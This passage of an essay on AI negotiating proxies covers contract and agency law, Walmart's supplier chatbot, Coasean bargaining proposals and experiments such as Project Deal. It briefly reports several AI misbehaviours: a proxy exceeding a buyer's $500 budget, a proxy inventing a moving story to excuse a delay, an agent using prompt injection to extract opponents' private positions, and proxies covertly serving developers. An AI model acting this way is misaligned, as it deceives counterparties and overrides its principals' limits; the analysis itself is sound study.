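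- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

A flour price of $195 would seem to meet both conditions. The liability clause probably fails the first, since limits on liability are common in supply contracts. The outcome for the Singapore trades would depend largely on when B2C2 had to know. Nobody at B2C2 knew at 11:52 p.m., but Boonen did by the time he claimed the bitcoin. Article 8 does not specify the moment, so a court could use it to reach either the majority's result or Mance's.

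The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, so the wording of their contracts matters. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that businesses could adopt, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. A small bakery would more likely agree to whatever terms the trading platform or the larger company had written.

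### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

UNCITRAL did not intend its rules to displace agency law, which has a more detailed account of when one person's deal binds another. The standard statement of US agency law is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which judges often follow although it is not a statute. Under the Restatement, an agent can bind a principal in three main ways.

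An agent has **actual authority** to act when he reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that she wants him to do so. This authority extends to steps that are necessary or incidental to the job. If the owner told a human broker to find flour below $0.80, he could reasonably assume that she would accept the usual terms of a flour contract. He could assume less if he knew that her current wholesaler covered all her losses and that the miller's clause would end that protection.

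**Apparent authority** exists when the other side, here the miller, reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief traces back to something the owner said or did. Her private limits on the broker then don't protect her. If she had told the miller that the broker handled all her flour purchases, the forbidden price of $0.95 could well bind her under the Restatement, though Hobbes's rules would have let her escape it.

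**Ratification**, in the narrower legal sense, lets a principal adopt an unauthorized act by saying so or by conduct that shows consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefits. The principal must accept the whole contract, so the owner could not keep the $0.78 price and reject the liability clause. She also could not wait to see how flour prices moved and then approve the contract if the miller had already withdrawn.

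Ratification generally requires knowledge of the material facts, but the Restatement releases a principal who approved without that knowledge only if she did not realize she lacked it. This condition matters a great deal for someone who approves a proxy's deal unread, because she may know that she lacks the facts.

Suppose the proxy had signed at $0.85, a price at which it was supposed to ask first, and then sent her a message with an "Approve" button. If the message claimed to list every important term but left out the liability clause, and she believed it, she has a good argument that her approval doesn't bind her. Her position is worse if she tapped the button without opening the message, because she knew that she didn't know the terms, and a court could conclude that she chose to take the risk. A court might reach the same conclusion if something in the message would have led a reasonable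 person to look further.

The rule also applies less widely than its wording suggests. At the original price of $0.78, a court that read the authority she gave the proxy as covering ordinary terms would find nothing for her to ratify, so her ignorance of the clause would be irrelevant. If the proxy asks before it signs, her approval is ordinary consent to a contract rather than ratification, and the law gives her much less protection if she agrees without reading. Asking first is still better practice, because it lets her refuse.

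### Instrument or agent

All of this assumes that agency law applies to an AI proxy, which lawyers dispute. Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the Restatement, argued in 2026 that AI systems are instruments of the people who use them, not legal agents. The Restatement's commentary already treated computer programs the same way. Its definition of agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship, and an agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. An AI proxy has no money to pay damages, and a court could not enforce a duty of loyalty against it.

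On the instrument view, the proxy's act is the owner's own act. A proxy that ignores her price limit has malfunctioned, like a scale that gives the wrong weight, and as between her and the miller, she bears the consequences. She cannot plead that it exceeded its authority. The rule about knowledge and ratification does not apply either, because there is no one else's act for her to approve. She would have to rely on mistake or unconscionability, or bring a claim against the supplier. This is harsh, but it gives the miller certainty and stops users from keeping the good deals and blaming the software for the bad ones.

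Other scholars find agency law more useful. Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in 2009 that courts treat software as an agent when analyzing the contracts it makes. Quoine cited their article at trial, but Thorley declined to rule on the legal relationship between computers and the people who use them. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), use agency law more as a guide to design. They compare an agent's implied authority with the problem of getting an AI system to act sensibly on incomplete instructions, and they argue that computer science has neglected loyalty, disclosure and the interests of third parties. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and economics to identify similar problems. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to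 interpret.

DeMott could accept most of what Riedl, Desai and Kolt recommend, because a company can build a tool to meet an agent's standards without the tool becoming an agent. DeMott's position does conflict with proposals like Chopra and White's, which would change who has to pay. The table applies each approach to three terms that might surprise the owner.

| Surprising term | Proxy as an instrument | Proxy treated as an agent | Model Law with Article 8 |
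|---|---|---|---|
| Liability limit that her instructions did not mention | Binds her | Probably binds her, as an ordinary term of a flour contract | Probably binds her |
| Price of $0.95, which she had forbidden | Binds her | Binds her if she gave the miller reason to trust the proxy, or if she ratifies it | Binds her, unless the miller should have known that she did not expect it |
| Price of $195 | Binds her unless the law of mistake releases her | Does not bind her, because no miller could reasonably believe that she had authorized it | Probably does not bind her |

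The forbidden price is the hardest case because the owner set a clear limit that the miller could not see. Treating the proxy as an agent seems to favor the owner, but it may make little difference in practice. A business that connects a proxy to a supplier's ordering system in effect tells the supplier that it may deal with the proxy, and that could be enough for apparent authority.

The choice could matter more in a dispute between the owner and the company that supplied the proxy. A human broker who kept quiet about the liability clause might have broken his duty to keep the owner informed, and she could sue him. If the proxy is an instrument, she has to show that the product was defective or that the supplier broke its contract with her, which the supplier wrote. Calling the proxy an agent would not give her anyone to collect damages from unless courts or legislatures placed the agent's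 duties on the supplier. The Model Law does not govern the relationship between owner and supplier, and UNCITRAL notes only that it does not affect any claim she may have under other law.

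## Bargaining people cannot afford to do themselves: Walmart's suppliers and proposals for everyone

The law will hold the bakery owner to most contracts her proxy makes, whether or not she has read them. How bad that is for her depends partly on what she could have gotten without one. Often she would have had no deal, because many deals are too small to be worth anyone's time to negotiate. Walmart has used negotiating software on such deals for several years, and some technologists and economists now imagine a similar tool for everyone.

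### Walmart's pilot

Like most large companies, Walmart buys small amounts from thousands of suppliers. Its buyers had no time to bargain with them, so these suppliers usually signed standard terms. Walmart Canada tried to change this with a chatbot from Pactum. The trial started with suppliers of things that Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

Remko Van Hoek, a professor at the University of Arkansas, and co-authors including Walmart executives described the pilot in Harvard Business Review in 2022. According to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which summarizes the article, the pilot lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers and five buyers. Walmart aimed for agreements with 20% of the suppliers and reached them with 64%. Talking Logistics applies the 64% to the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, which would mean 64 deals, while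 *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply chain association ASCM, applies it to the 89 that took part, which would mean 57.

The average deal took 11 days, saved Walmart 1.5% and gave it 35 days to pay. On a contract worth $20,000 a year, 1.5% is $300, which would pay for little of a negotiator's time. But the software can run 2,000 negotiations at once, so small savings are still worth pursuing. ASCM reports that after Walmart extended the program to the United States, Chile and South Africa, it reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved 3% on average.

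People at Walmart still made the main decisions, but in advance. Van Hoek explained on a Walton College podcast that buyers chose which suppliers to approach, provided the data and worked out the negotiating scenarios. According to ASCM, the chatbot had precise limits on what it could concede, including on payment and termination. The bakery owner gave her proxy only a price limit, whereas Walmart had lawyers and finance staff to think about the other terms.

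The suppliers negotiated for themselves, and they could leave the chat and come back after thinking it over. Van Hoek counts this as a benefit, since they previously had to accept Walmart's usual terms. So by automating its own side, Walmart seems to have given suppliers more authorship of their contracts.

The suppliers' results are harder to judge because the published averages measure Walmart's gains, not what suppliers received in return for lower prices and later payment. ASCM reports that more than 80% of the suppliers found the system straightforward. A promotional interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) turns this into the much stronger claim that 80% preferred the experience and considered the outcome fair.

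The buyer's instructions to its chatbot probably matter a great deal. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), students and professional negotiators played suppliers against a chatbot buyer. When the chatbot was told to be competitive rather than collaborative, it won bigger discounts and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. But the suppliers trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. A retailer with thousands of small suppliers might accept that loss of goodwill.

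### Who approves the deals now

Companies differ on whether a person approves each deal. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's AI settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement. PYMNTS reported that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to make binding contracts.

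According to *Capture savings*, a Pactum product page, customers set rules and thresholds before a round of negotiations begins, and anything outside them goes to the customer's staff. The system also records every offer and counteroffer. Such a record would have shown the bakery owner that the miller had offered full liability at $0.80.

In these arrangements a person at Walmart approves the rules and a person at the supplier approves the deal. If suppliers start using proxies too, a contract may be made without anyone at the supplier approving it. The proposals for mass bargaining mostly concern negotiations with software on both sides.

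### Deals that cost more to make than they are worth

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people could settle many conflicts by private agreement, without a regulator. In practice, they have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the agreement, and the costs of doing so, called transaction costs, can exceed what the deal is worth.

Suppose the flour truck reaches the bakery at 5 a.m. and wakes a neighbor. The neighbor would pay up to $600 a year for later deliveries, which would cost the bakery owner $400. If the neighbor pays her $500, each of them is $100 better off. But if each also had to spend $150 on time and legal advice, the deal would cost $300 to make and gain them only $200, so they would leave things as they are. If proxies could do the same work for $5 each, the deal would go ahead and leave $190 to share.

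This example assumes that the owner has a right to early deliveries. If the neighbor had a right to quiet instead, the owner would have to pay at least $600 to keep a delivery time worth $400 to her, so she would move the delivery at her own expense. The truck comes later in both cases, but the owner is $500 worse off than under the first rule and the neighbor is $500 better off. Easy bargaining can therefore lead to the best delivery time, but it doesn't determine who ought to pay for it.

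### Proxies for everyone

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes extending this kind of bargaining to much of daily life. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have a proxy with detailed information about their preferences. If your child had asthma, your proxy would charge diesel trucks a fee to enter your street, and each truck's proxy would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbor in labor needed to reach the hospital, the proxies would drop the price at once. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions.

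Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd sums, and suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each owner would privately enter the minimum they would accept, and the club would make a single offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. The argument doesn't quite work if everyone has to agree. If three owners have minimums of $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, a price acceptable to all of them must be at least $40,000, so the third owner sets it. If the developer would pay $150,000 in total, that owner can claim a minimum of $50,000 and get it.

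Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim. That would discourage exaggeration, but some of the problem would remain however little time and money bargaining took. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two sides keep their reservation values private, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile deal without money from outside.

The essay also leaves much to government. Courts would still enforce contracts, legislatures would decide who starts with which rights, and the state would forbid some things at any price, such as making pathogens. Poor people would get vouchers for proxies. Krier admits that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. A voucher would give that farmer a better negotiator but would not remove his need for cash.

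In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious about the overall effect. They expect proxies to search more widely than people can and to resist advertising that contains no information. Proxies could also make better matching systems practical. One well-known method for matching workers to jobs requires each side to rank all its options, which is too much work for most people but not for software that already has data on their tastes.

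Easy bargaining can also crowd a market. If tailoring a job application takes no effort, each applicant has reason to send hundreds. Employers then have to sort through them all, and an application no longer shows that the applicant particularly wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on people's welfare is an empirical question.

Governments and lawyers have also taken up the idea. Obadia (2026) sets out a research program at ARIA, a British government research agency, on AI agents as "faithful representatives" that search and negotiate for people. In *Copyright and Agentic Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick imagine proxies negotiating over the use of creative works and warn that the proxies might collude.

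### How well AI models bargain with each other

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between language models, using nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was, so the seller had to guess it from the buyer's behavior. Liang and Xu compared the results with a theoretical optimum in which two rational bargainers update their beliefs correctly after every offer.

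The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. If delay is free, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, where the theory predicts 1.25, and the simulation made each round costly. In the simplest case, where both sides are equally patient, a surplus of $S$ agreed in round $t$ is worth

$$\delta^{\,t-1} S$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. At $\delta = 0.9$, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. Across the study, delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the largest possible surplus.

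That loss is probably too large for two proxies that exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu call it a stress test. It would be more realistic for a proxy that had to wait for its principal's answer each round.

The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. An automatic check on profit would stop most such contracts, but the models in the study had an exact formula for profit, and the bakery owner has no formula that includes the cost of a contaminated delivery.

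The split of the surplus depended heavily on which company made the models. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If those shares carried over to the flour contract's $4,800 surplus, the owner would get $1,920 with OpenAI's models on both sides and $3,360 with Alibaba's. A stronger model did not always get a larger share. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to other companies' best models.

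The patience setting accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design could explain. A principal can choose this setting freely, so someone in a hurry can have a proxy that bargains patiently. Each side in the study knew the other's setting, so the effect may be smaller when the other side has to guess. Still, if the bakery owner left the setting at its default, the company that chose the default could influence the price of her flour more than she did.

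### What can go wrong, and who profits

The deal over the 5 a.m. truck depended on the neighbor's proxy accurately estimating what quiet was worth to the neighbor. If its estimate is $300, there is no deal, because the bakery owner needs $400, and each side misses out on a $100 gain. If its estimate is $900, the proxies might split the difference between $400 and $900 and agree on $650. The neighbor then pays $50 more than the quiet is worth, and the owner gains $250.

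Shahidi and colleagues expect such errors to be a bigger problem the more things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about many things, such as the commute, the schools and the layout. The seller's proxy may therefore be reliable well before the buyer's.

A proxy that has more information about its principal can also reveal more. PYMNTS describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one of the best performers used prompt injection (inserting text that the other system treats as an instruction) to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. Against an agent like that, the neighbor might do better with a proxy that had only a rough idea of the $600.

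A proxy's disloyalty is harder to notice than its mistakes. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose interests a proxy may serve without its user's knowledge. Suppose the company behind the neighbor's proxy earns commission on soundproof windows. The proxy recommends windows that cost $590 a year, $200 of which goes to the company, and never contacts the bakery. The neighbor sleeps well and is $10 better off, so they have no complaint.

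Krier expects competition to solve this, because users can quickly leave a "parasitic" proxy if switching is very easy. But the neighbor, like the bakery owner with her 13% saving, sees no reason to leave. Stocker and Lehr argue for measurement systems that can detect such misalignment from outside, which seems a necessary addition to Krier's plan.

Competition may also be weak from the start. If only one company could supply proxies to both the neighbor and the bakery owner, it could charge each of them $95 a year. Each would still be $5 better off than without the deal, and the company would collect $190. Software is cheap to copy, which should hold fees down, but a proxy also needs access to the places where people trade, and the owners of those places can refuse it.

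Shahidi and colleagues distinguish proxies that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" proxies, which the platform lends out as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's own proxy may work more smoothly, but it may also steer users toward what the platform wants to sell. (One of the five economists works for Amazon.)

Retailers are already deciding which kind their customers can use, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a gateway for customers' AI agents in October 2026, along with terms for using it. Sunil's *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (2026) reports that the arrangement includes purchase approvals and contrasts it with Amazon's efforts to block outside agents. Walmart's approach is more open, but a shopper's proxy still operates on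 terms written by Walmart, the other party to the purchase.

### Whether obedient proxies are enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their institutions, and this could happen even if every proxy is accurate and loyal and users have plenty to choose from. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system disobeys.

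Agreements could drift in a similar way. A small supplier might let its proxy grant a discount of up to 1.5% at each yearly renewal. If the retailer's proxy asks for the full 1.5% every time and gets it, the price will be 14% lower after ten years, even though every renewal was within the supplier's instructions. A human salesperson might have balked in the fourth year or told the retailer's buyer that the firm was in trouble, but two proxies that were only following their limits would do neither.

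Critics of the disempowerment argument reply that people with loyal and capable AI advisers would see such a drift coming and use their votes and property to stop it. A good proxy could warn the supplier that its price was shrinking. The supplier could also see the decline in its own accounts, but a liability clause that got a little worse each year would not show up there until something went wrong.

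A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. The supplier can refuse the next discount if the retailer still needs its goods. Proxies make bargaining cheaper, but they don't give people more to bargain with. Even with the best negotiator, a worker whose job AI has taken over may still have no labor that an employer wants to buy.

Krier's residents are in a stronger position because they have a legal right to object to the factory's emissions. But that right depends on the state continuing to enforce it. Krier concedes that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, since nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier proposes making government more transparent through automated audits and monitoring for corruption. That would help as long as officials still had to fear how voters would respond to the results, but Kulveit and co-authors doubt that officials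 always will.

Their argument is much weaker against Walmart's pilot. The small suppliers had been signing standard terms, so the chatbot did not replace any bargaining between people, and Walmart still needed the shopping carts they sold. The risk is greater where software replaces people who used to talk to each other. Walmart's program has moved somewhat in that direction, since by 2023 it also included some mid-sized suppliers and some goods for resale.

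## How people judge deals their AI proxies struck: Project Deal and later experiments

People can abandon a bad proxy only if they recognize that it is bad. Anthropic's *Project Deal* provides some evidence of how well they can tell. In December 2025, AI proxies traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four separate markets. Anthropic secretly gave some proxies a weaker model, then asked the employees what they thought of the deals.

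### One office, four markets

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their proxy to bargain. The answers shaped the proxy's written instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. Anthropic later paid this out as a gift card, adjusted for what the employee had bought and sold.

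The proxies took turns in random order on Anthropic's Slack to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Unlike proxies in some other experiments, they couldn't consult their principals. Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy proxies this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every proxy used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants brought in and exchanged the goods for only one run, in which every proxy used Opus. They didn't find out which run it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

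In the real run, the proxies made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One man's proxy bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another proxy, arranging a free day out with an employee's dog, excused a late reply by making up a story about moving to a new home. Most participants still said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from an AI company, though, so they probably liked the idea more than most people would.

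### What the stronger model was worth

The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked $40 and then came down.

The average differences were smaller. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's proxy and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a weaker proxy cost its principal roughly a fifth of the median price or an eighth of the mean. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

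Anthropic also reports a larger gap. Buyers with Haiku paid sellers with Opus $24.18 on average, while buyers with Opus paid sellers with Opus $18.63. But these averages cover different sets of goods, so part of the difference may come from what people were buying. The $2.45 figure is a better guide because it compares prices for the same item.

Each person had little money at stake. The real run produced 186 deals with two parties each, an average of 5.4 deals per person. At a loss of about $2.50 per deal, a weaker proxy would have cost its principal around $14, plus whatever the principal would have gained from the two deals the proxy failed to make.

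### Whether anyone noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concluded that the inequality was "imperceptible to the participants", and The Decoder reported in the headline of *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* that the losers don't even notice.

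The fairness ratings only weakly support that conclusion. Someone who wanted to get rid of a broken bike could consider $38 a fair price and still know that $65 would have been better. An average on this scale can also hide unfairness. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer, sellers who knew that Haiku had got them too little would pull the average down, and buyers who knew that it had paid too much would pull it up. The average could then be close to 4 even if everyone had noticed their bad deal.

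In the survey, people also ranked the four runs by everything their proxy had bought and sold for them. This is a better test because they could see all four sets of results side by side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run.

If all 28 people had ranked the two runs by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would turn up about 34% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with people being unable to tell the difference, but also with most people preferring the stronger model's deals, since it fits any true share preferring Opus from roughly 40% to nearly 80%. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if 70% of people in general preferred the Opus results, a sample of this size would reach that mark only about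 half the time. To have a good chance of detecting the 61% preference observed here, Anthropic would have needed about 170 people.

The satisfaction ratings have the same problem. Opus users rated their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 0.7 points.

Even a larger sample would not show whether participants failed to notice worse deals or noticed and didn't care. A participant might see that her bike had sold for $27 less in one run and still rank that run first because it also got her a chair she wanted. For someone with a job at an AI company in San Francisco, $14 may be too little to think about. Nobody lost the money, because the only run with real consequences used Opus for everyone.

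Anthropic could test whether people noticed the weaker model, separately from whether they minded it, by paying participants to guess which of their proxies had used it. Repeating the test with goods worth thousands of dollars would then show how much they minded.

The warning may well be right despite the weak evidence. Participants in *Project Deal* could compare four outcomes, but the bakery owner sees only one. She knows she pays $0.78 for flour, but without a second market to compare, she can't tell whether a better proxy would have got it for $0.72.

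### Larger purchases and broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations with higher nominal stakes, over cars, electronics and real estate. Nine language models played both buyer and seller against one another, using real retail prices. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The models included GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well out of date, so the results are better evidence that gaps between proxies can matter than of how large those gaps are today.

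Buyers with a weaker proxy paid about 2% more than they would have if the proxies had been evenly matched, and sellers with a weaker proxy lost up to 14% of their profit, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). An extra 2% is about 24 cents on a $12 item, but it would be $8,000 on a $400,000 house, which few people would ignore if they knew about it.

In the simulation, the seller's choice of model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. *Project Deal* found no gap this large between sellers and buyers. The difference may come from the simulation's rules, which gave only the seller the wholesale cost.

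Some proxies also broke their limits. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the proxy agreed to $900. A real customer would notice the overspending as soon as the bill arrived. The extra 2% is harder to detect because the price is within the budget and looks like a discount.

A limit could affect the price even when the proxy obeyed it. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer's proxy to get the lowest possible price, yet proxies with large budgets compromised sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. If current proxies still behave this way, raising the bakery owner's limit from $0.80 to $0.90 might make her proxy bargain less hard and pay more for the same flour, even though she meant the limit only as a maximum.

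### Generosity in the book market

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel to *Project Deal*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their proxies traded the books on an open floor. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

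Proxies told to be tough and merciless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative proxies accepted lower-ranked books so that every proxy could get one.

How much people lost when their proxies gave way depends on whether the proxies were using the people's own rankings or guessing at them. 凤凰网 describes employees giving their proxies a list of books in order of preference. In Anthropic's own account, which is presumably more reliable, the proxy had only a short chat about what the person liked to read, and the person's ranking of ten books was used to score the proxy's guesses. If Anthropic's account is right, a proxy that gave way accepted a book it predicted its principal would like less. Since the proxies often misjudged their principals' tastes, some of these concessions may have left the person with the better book by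 accident.

It is less clear whether the employees had authorized the generosity. Anthropic says the goal was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy. Someone who joins an office book swap with that aim has arguably agreed to a little give and take, and a human friend trading for them could reasonably assume so. But the organizer set that goal, and neither it nor the proxy's generosity amounts to an instruction from the employee. Anthropic's summary describes a chat about reading tastes but doesn't mention asking employees whether the proxy should settle for less to help a stranger.

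Pitkin's test is whether the principals would object if they knew what their proxy had done, and colleagues in the same company can differ on that. One participant in *Project Deal* said he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and to help others explore their hobbies. Another told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. A proxy that gave up a good book for a colleague's sake would have represented the first participant well and the second badly.

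Getting the wrong free book does little harm, and nobody lost a real book when a proxy made a concession in one of the re-runs. In the flour contract, the same behavior would cost the owner money. Suppose her proxy could have gotten a price of $0.78 but agreed to $0.80 because the miller seemed to be struggling. The price would be within her limit, so the proxy would not have to ask her, and she would pay an extra $480 a year without knowing she was helping the miller. She might have been glad to help if the proxy had asked, but it would have been her choice.

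Anthropic appears to be working on this problem. 凤凰网 reports that the company has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client's interests while keeping the result of a negotiation fair. It has also explored having users supply a signed document that confirms the proxy's task and the rules it must follow. The document could include a line about generosity, but the user would have to care enough about the subject to fill it in.

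### Instructions to bargain hard

Proxies that add unrequested generosity might also fail to bargain hard when asked to. In *Project Deal*, Claude read the interview transcripts afterwards and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their proxies were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay less when buying.

Anthropic doesn't think its proxies were ignoring instructions. For example, one employee asked his proxy to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it sold a toy dog with a speech about drought and dust storms. The company concluded that model quality mattered much more than prompting. The figures below support this only in part. Their ranges are approximate, calculated from the p-values Anthropic published.

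| Comparison in *Project Deal* | Estimated effect | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, price paid by buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive instructions, price paid by buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Aggressive instructions, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |

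A better model and aggressive instructions had similar estimated effects on the chance of a sale, and neither effect was statistically significant. The evidence suggests that a better model saved buyers more money than aggressive instructions did, but the experiment cannot rule out that the instructions saved them as much.

Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more for the items they sold. Anthropic traced almost all of this to the asking prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average, and the remaining difference was not significant. Separating out asking prices is a sensible way to isolate the effect of bargaining style, but an asking price is also an instruction. These sellers may have earned more because of the price they gave Claude rather than the style they requested, or they may have had better things to sell.

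### Different writers, different prices

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that the person behind an AI proxy mattered a great deal. In its experiment, participants wrote instructions for proxies that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of proxies had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it.

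Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. Their bonus was the average surplus their two proxies won, divided by 1,000. Someone whose proxies took half the surplus in both roles earned $2.

Everyone therefore had the same aim and the same car. Results still varied systematically with the person who had written the instructions, beyond the random variation in language models' answers. Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation. The wording, converted into a set of numbers representing its meaning, explained 63%, though the true share may be lower because a long set of numbers can fit some variation by chance. Using a better model made little difference.

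Imas reports that gender and personality helped predict how well people's proxies did, even though the proxies had no information about their authors. Sometimes the relationship was the opposite of the one seen in negotiations between people. Outcomes also varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Someone who negotiates well therefore can't assume that their proxy will too. Imas calls the ability to get a proxy to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and finds that some kinds of people have more of it than others.

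The participants' influence on their deals is weaker evidence of authorship than it first appears, because they all wanted the same thing and so the influence did not come from their aims. Two bakery owners with identical needs and limits could pay different prices, without either choosing to, because one writes clearer instructions. The one who paid more would probably never find out.

Several differences in design could explain why instructions mattered so much here and so little in *Project Deal*. The car buyers and sellers wrote an entire strategy themselves and could revise it after watching it fail. Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for a few minutes and never saw a practice run. Anthropic also tested only whether the instructions called for aggression, while the car experiment measured the effect of everything in the text, so other parts of the instructions could matter a great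 deal even if aggression does not.

The markets also differed. Two proxies negotiating over one car can settle anywhere between $18,000 and $22,000. In an office with dozens of proxies, a buyer who makes very low offers may lose the item to someone else, and a seller who holds out may lose buyers to other goods. This competition limits how much a bargaining style can change the price.

The disagreement about models is harder to explain. Anthropic compared its best model with its smallest, so it may have tested a wider gap in ability. Detailed instructions might also make up for a weaker model's poor judgment in a way that a short interview cannot. Neither experiment varied both the model and the amount of instruction, which could settle the question.

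### Warm proxies and tough ones

Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors collected far more data by running a competition in which contestants wrote the instructions for AI proxies. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzes the more than 180,000 negotiations between those proxies.

Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament between AI proxies whose participants came from more than 40 countries. They practiced on the sale of a used lamp, then entered their proxies, each of which bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organizers scored each proxy on the value it claimed for itself, the value both sides created together, the impression it made and its efficiency.

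Warm proxies, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on all the main measures, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless proxy would win. Dominant proxies claimed a larger share when they reached a deal, but they ended more negotiations without one. The overall winner planned each offer by working through its goals, the possible concessions and the other side's priorities.

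This pattern might explain why aggression had no clear effect in *Project Deal*. If tough proxies get better prices but lose some deals, the two effects partly cancel. But the tournament doesn't prove that warmth causes success, because participants chose their own instructions, and those who thought to make a proxy friendly may also have written better instructions in other ways.

The bakery owner could face the same trade-off. Suppose that telling her proxy to be tough would lower the price from $0.78 to $0.76 and raise her yearly gain from $2,880 to $3,360, but only if the miller agreed. If toughness made the talks fail more than one time in seven, she would do better on average with a milder proxy. Because "be tough" sounds like an instruction about manners, she may not realize that she is also deciding how much risk to take.

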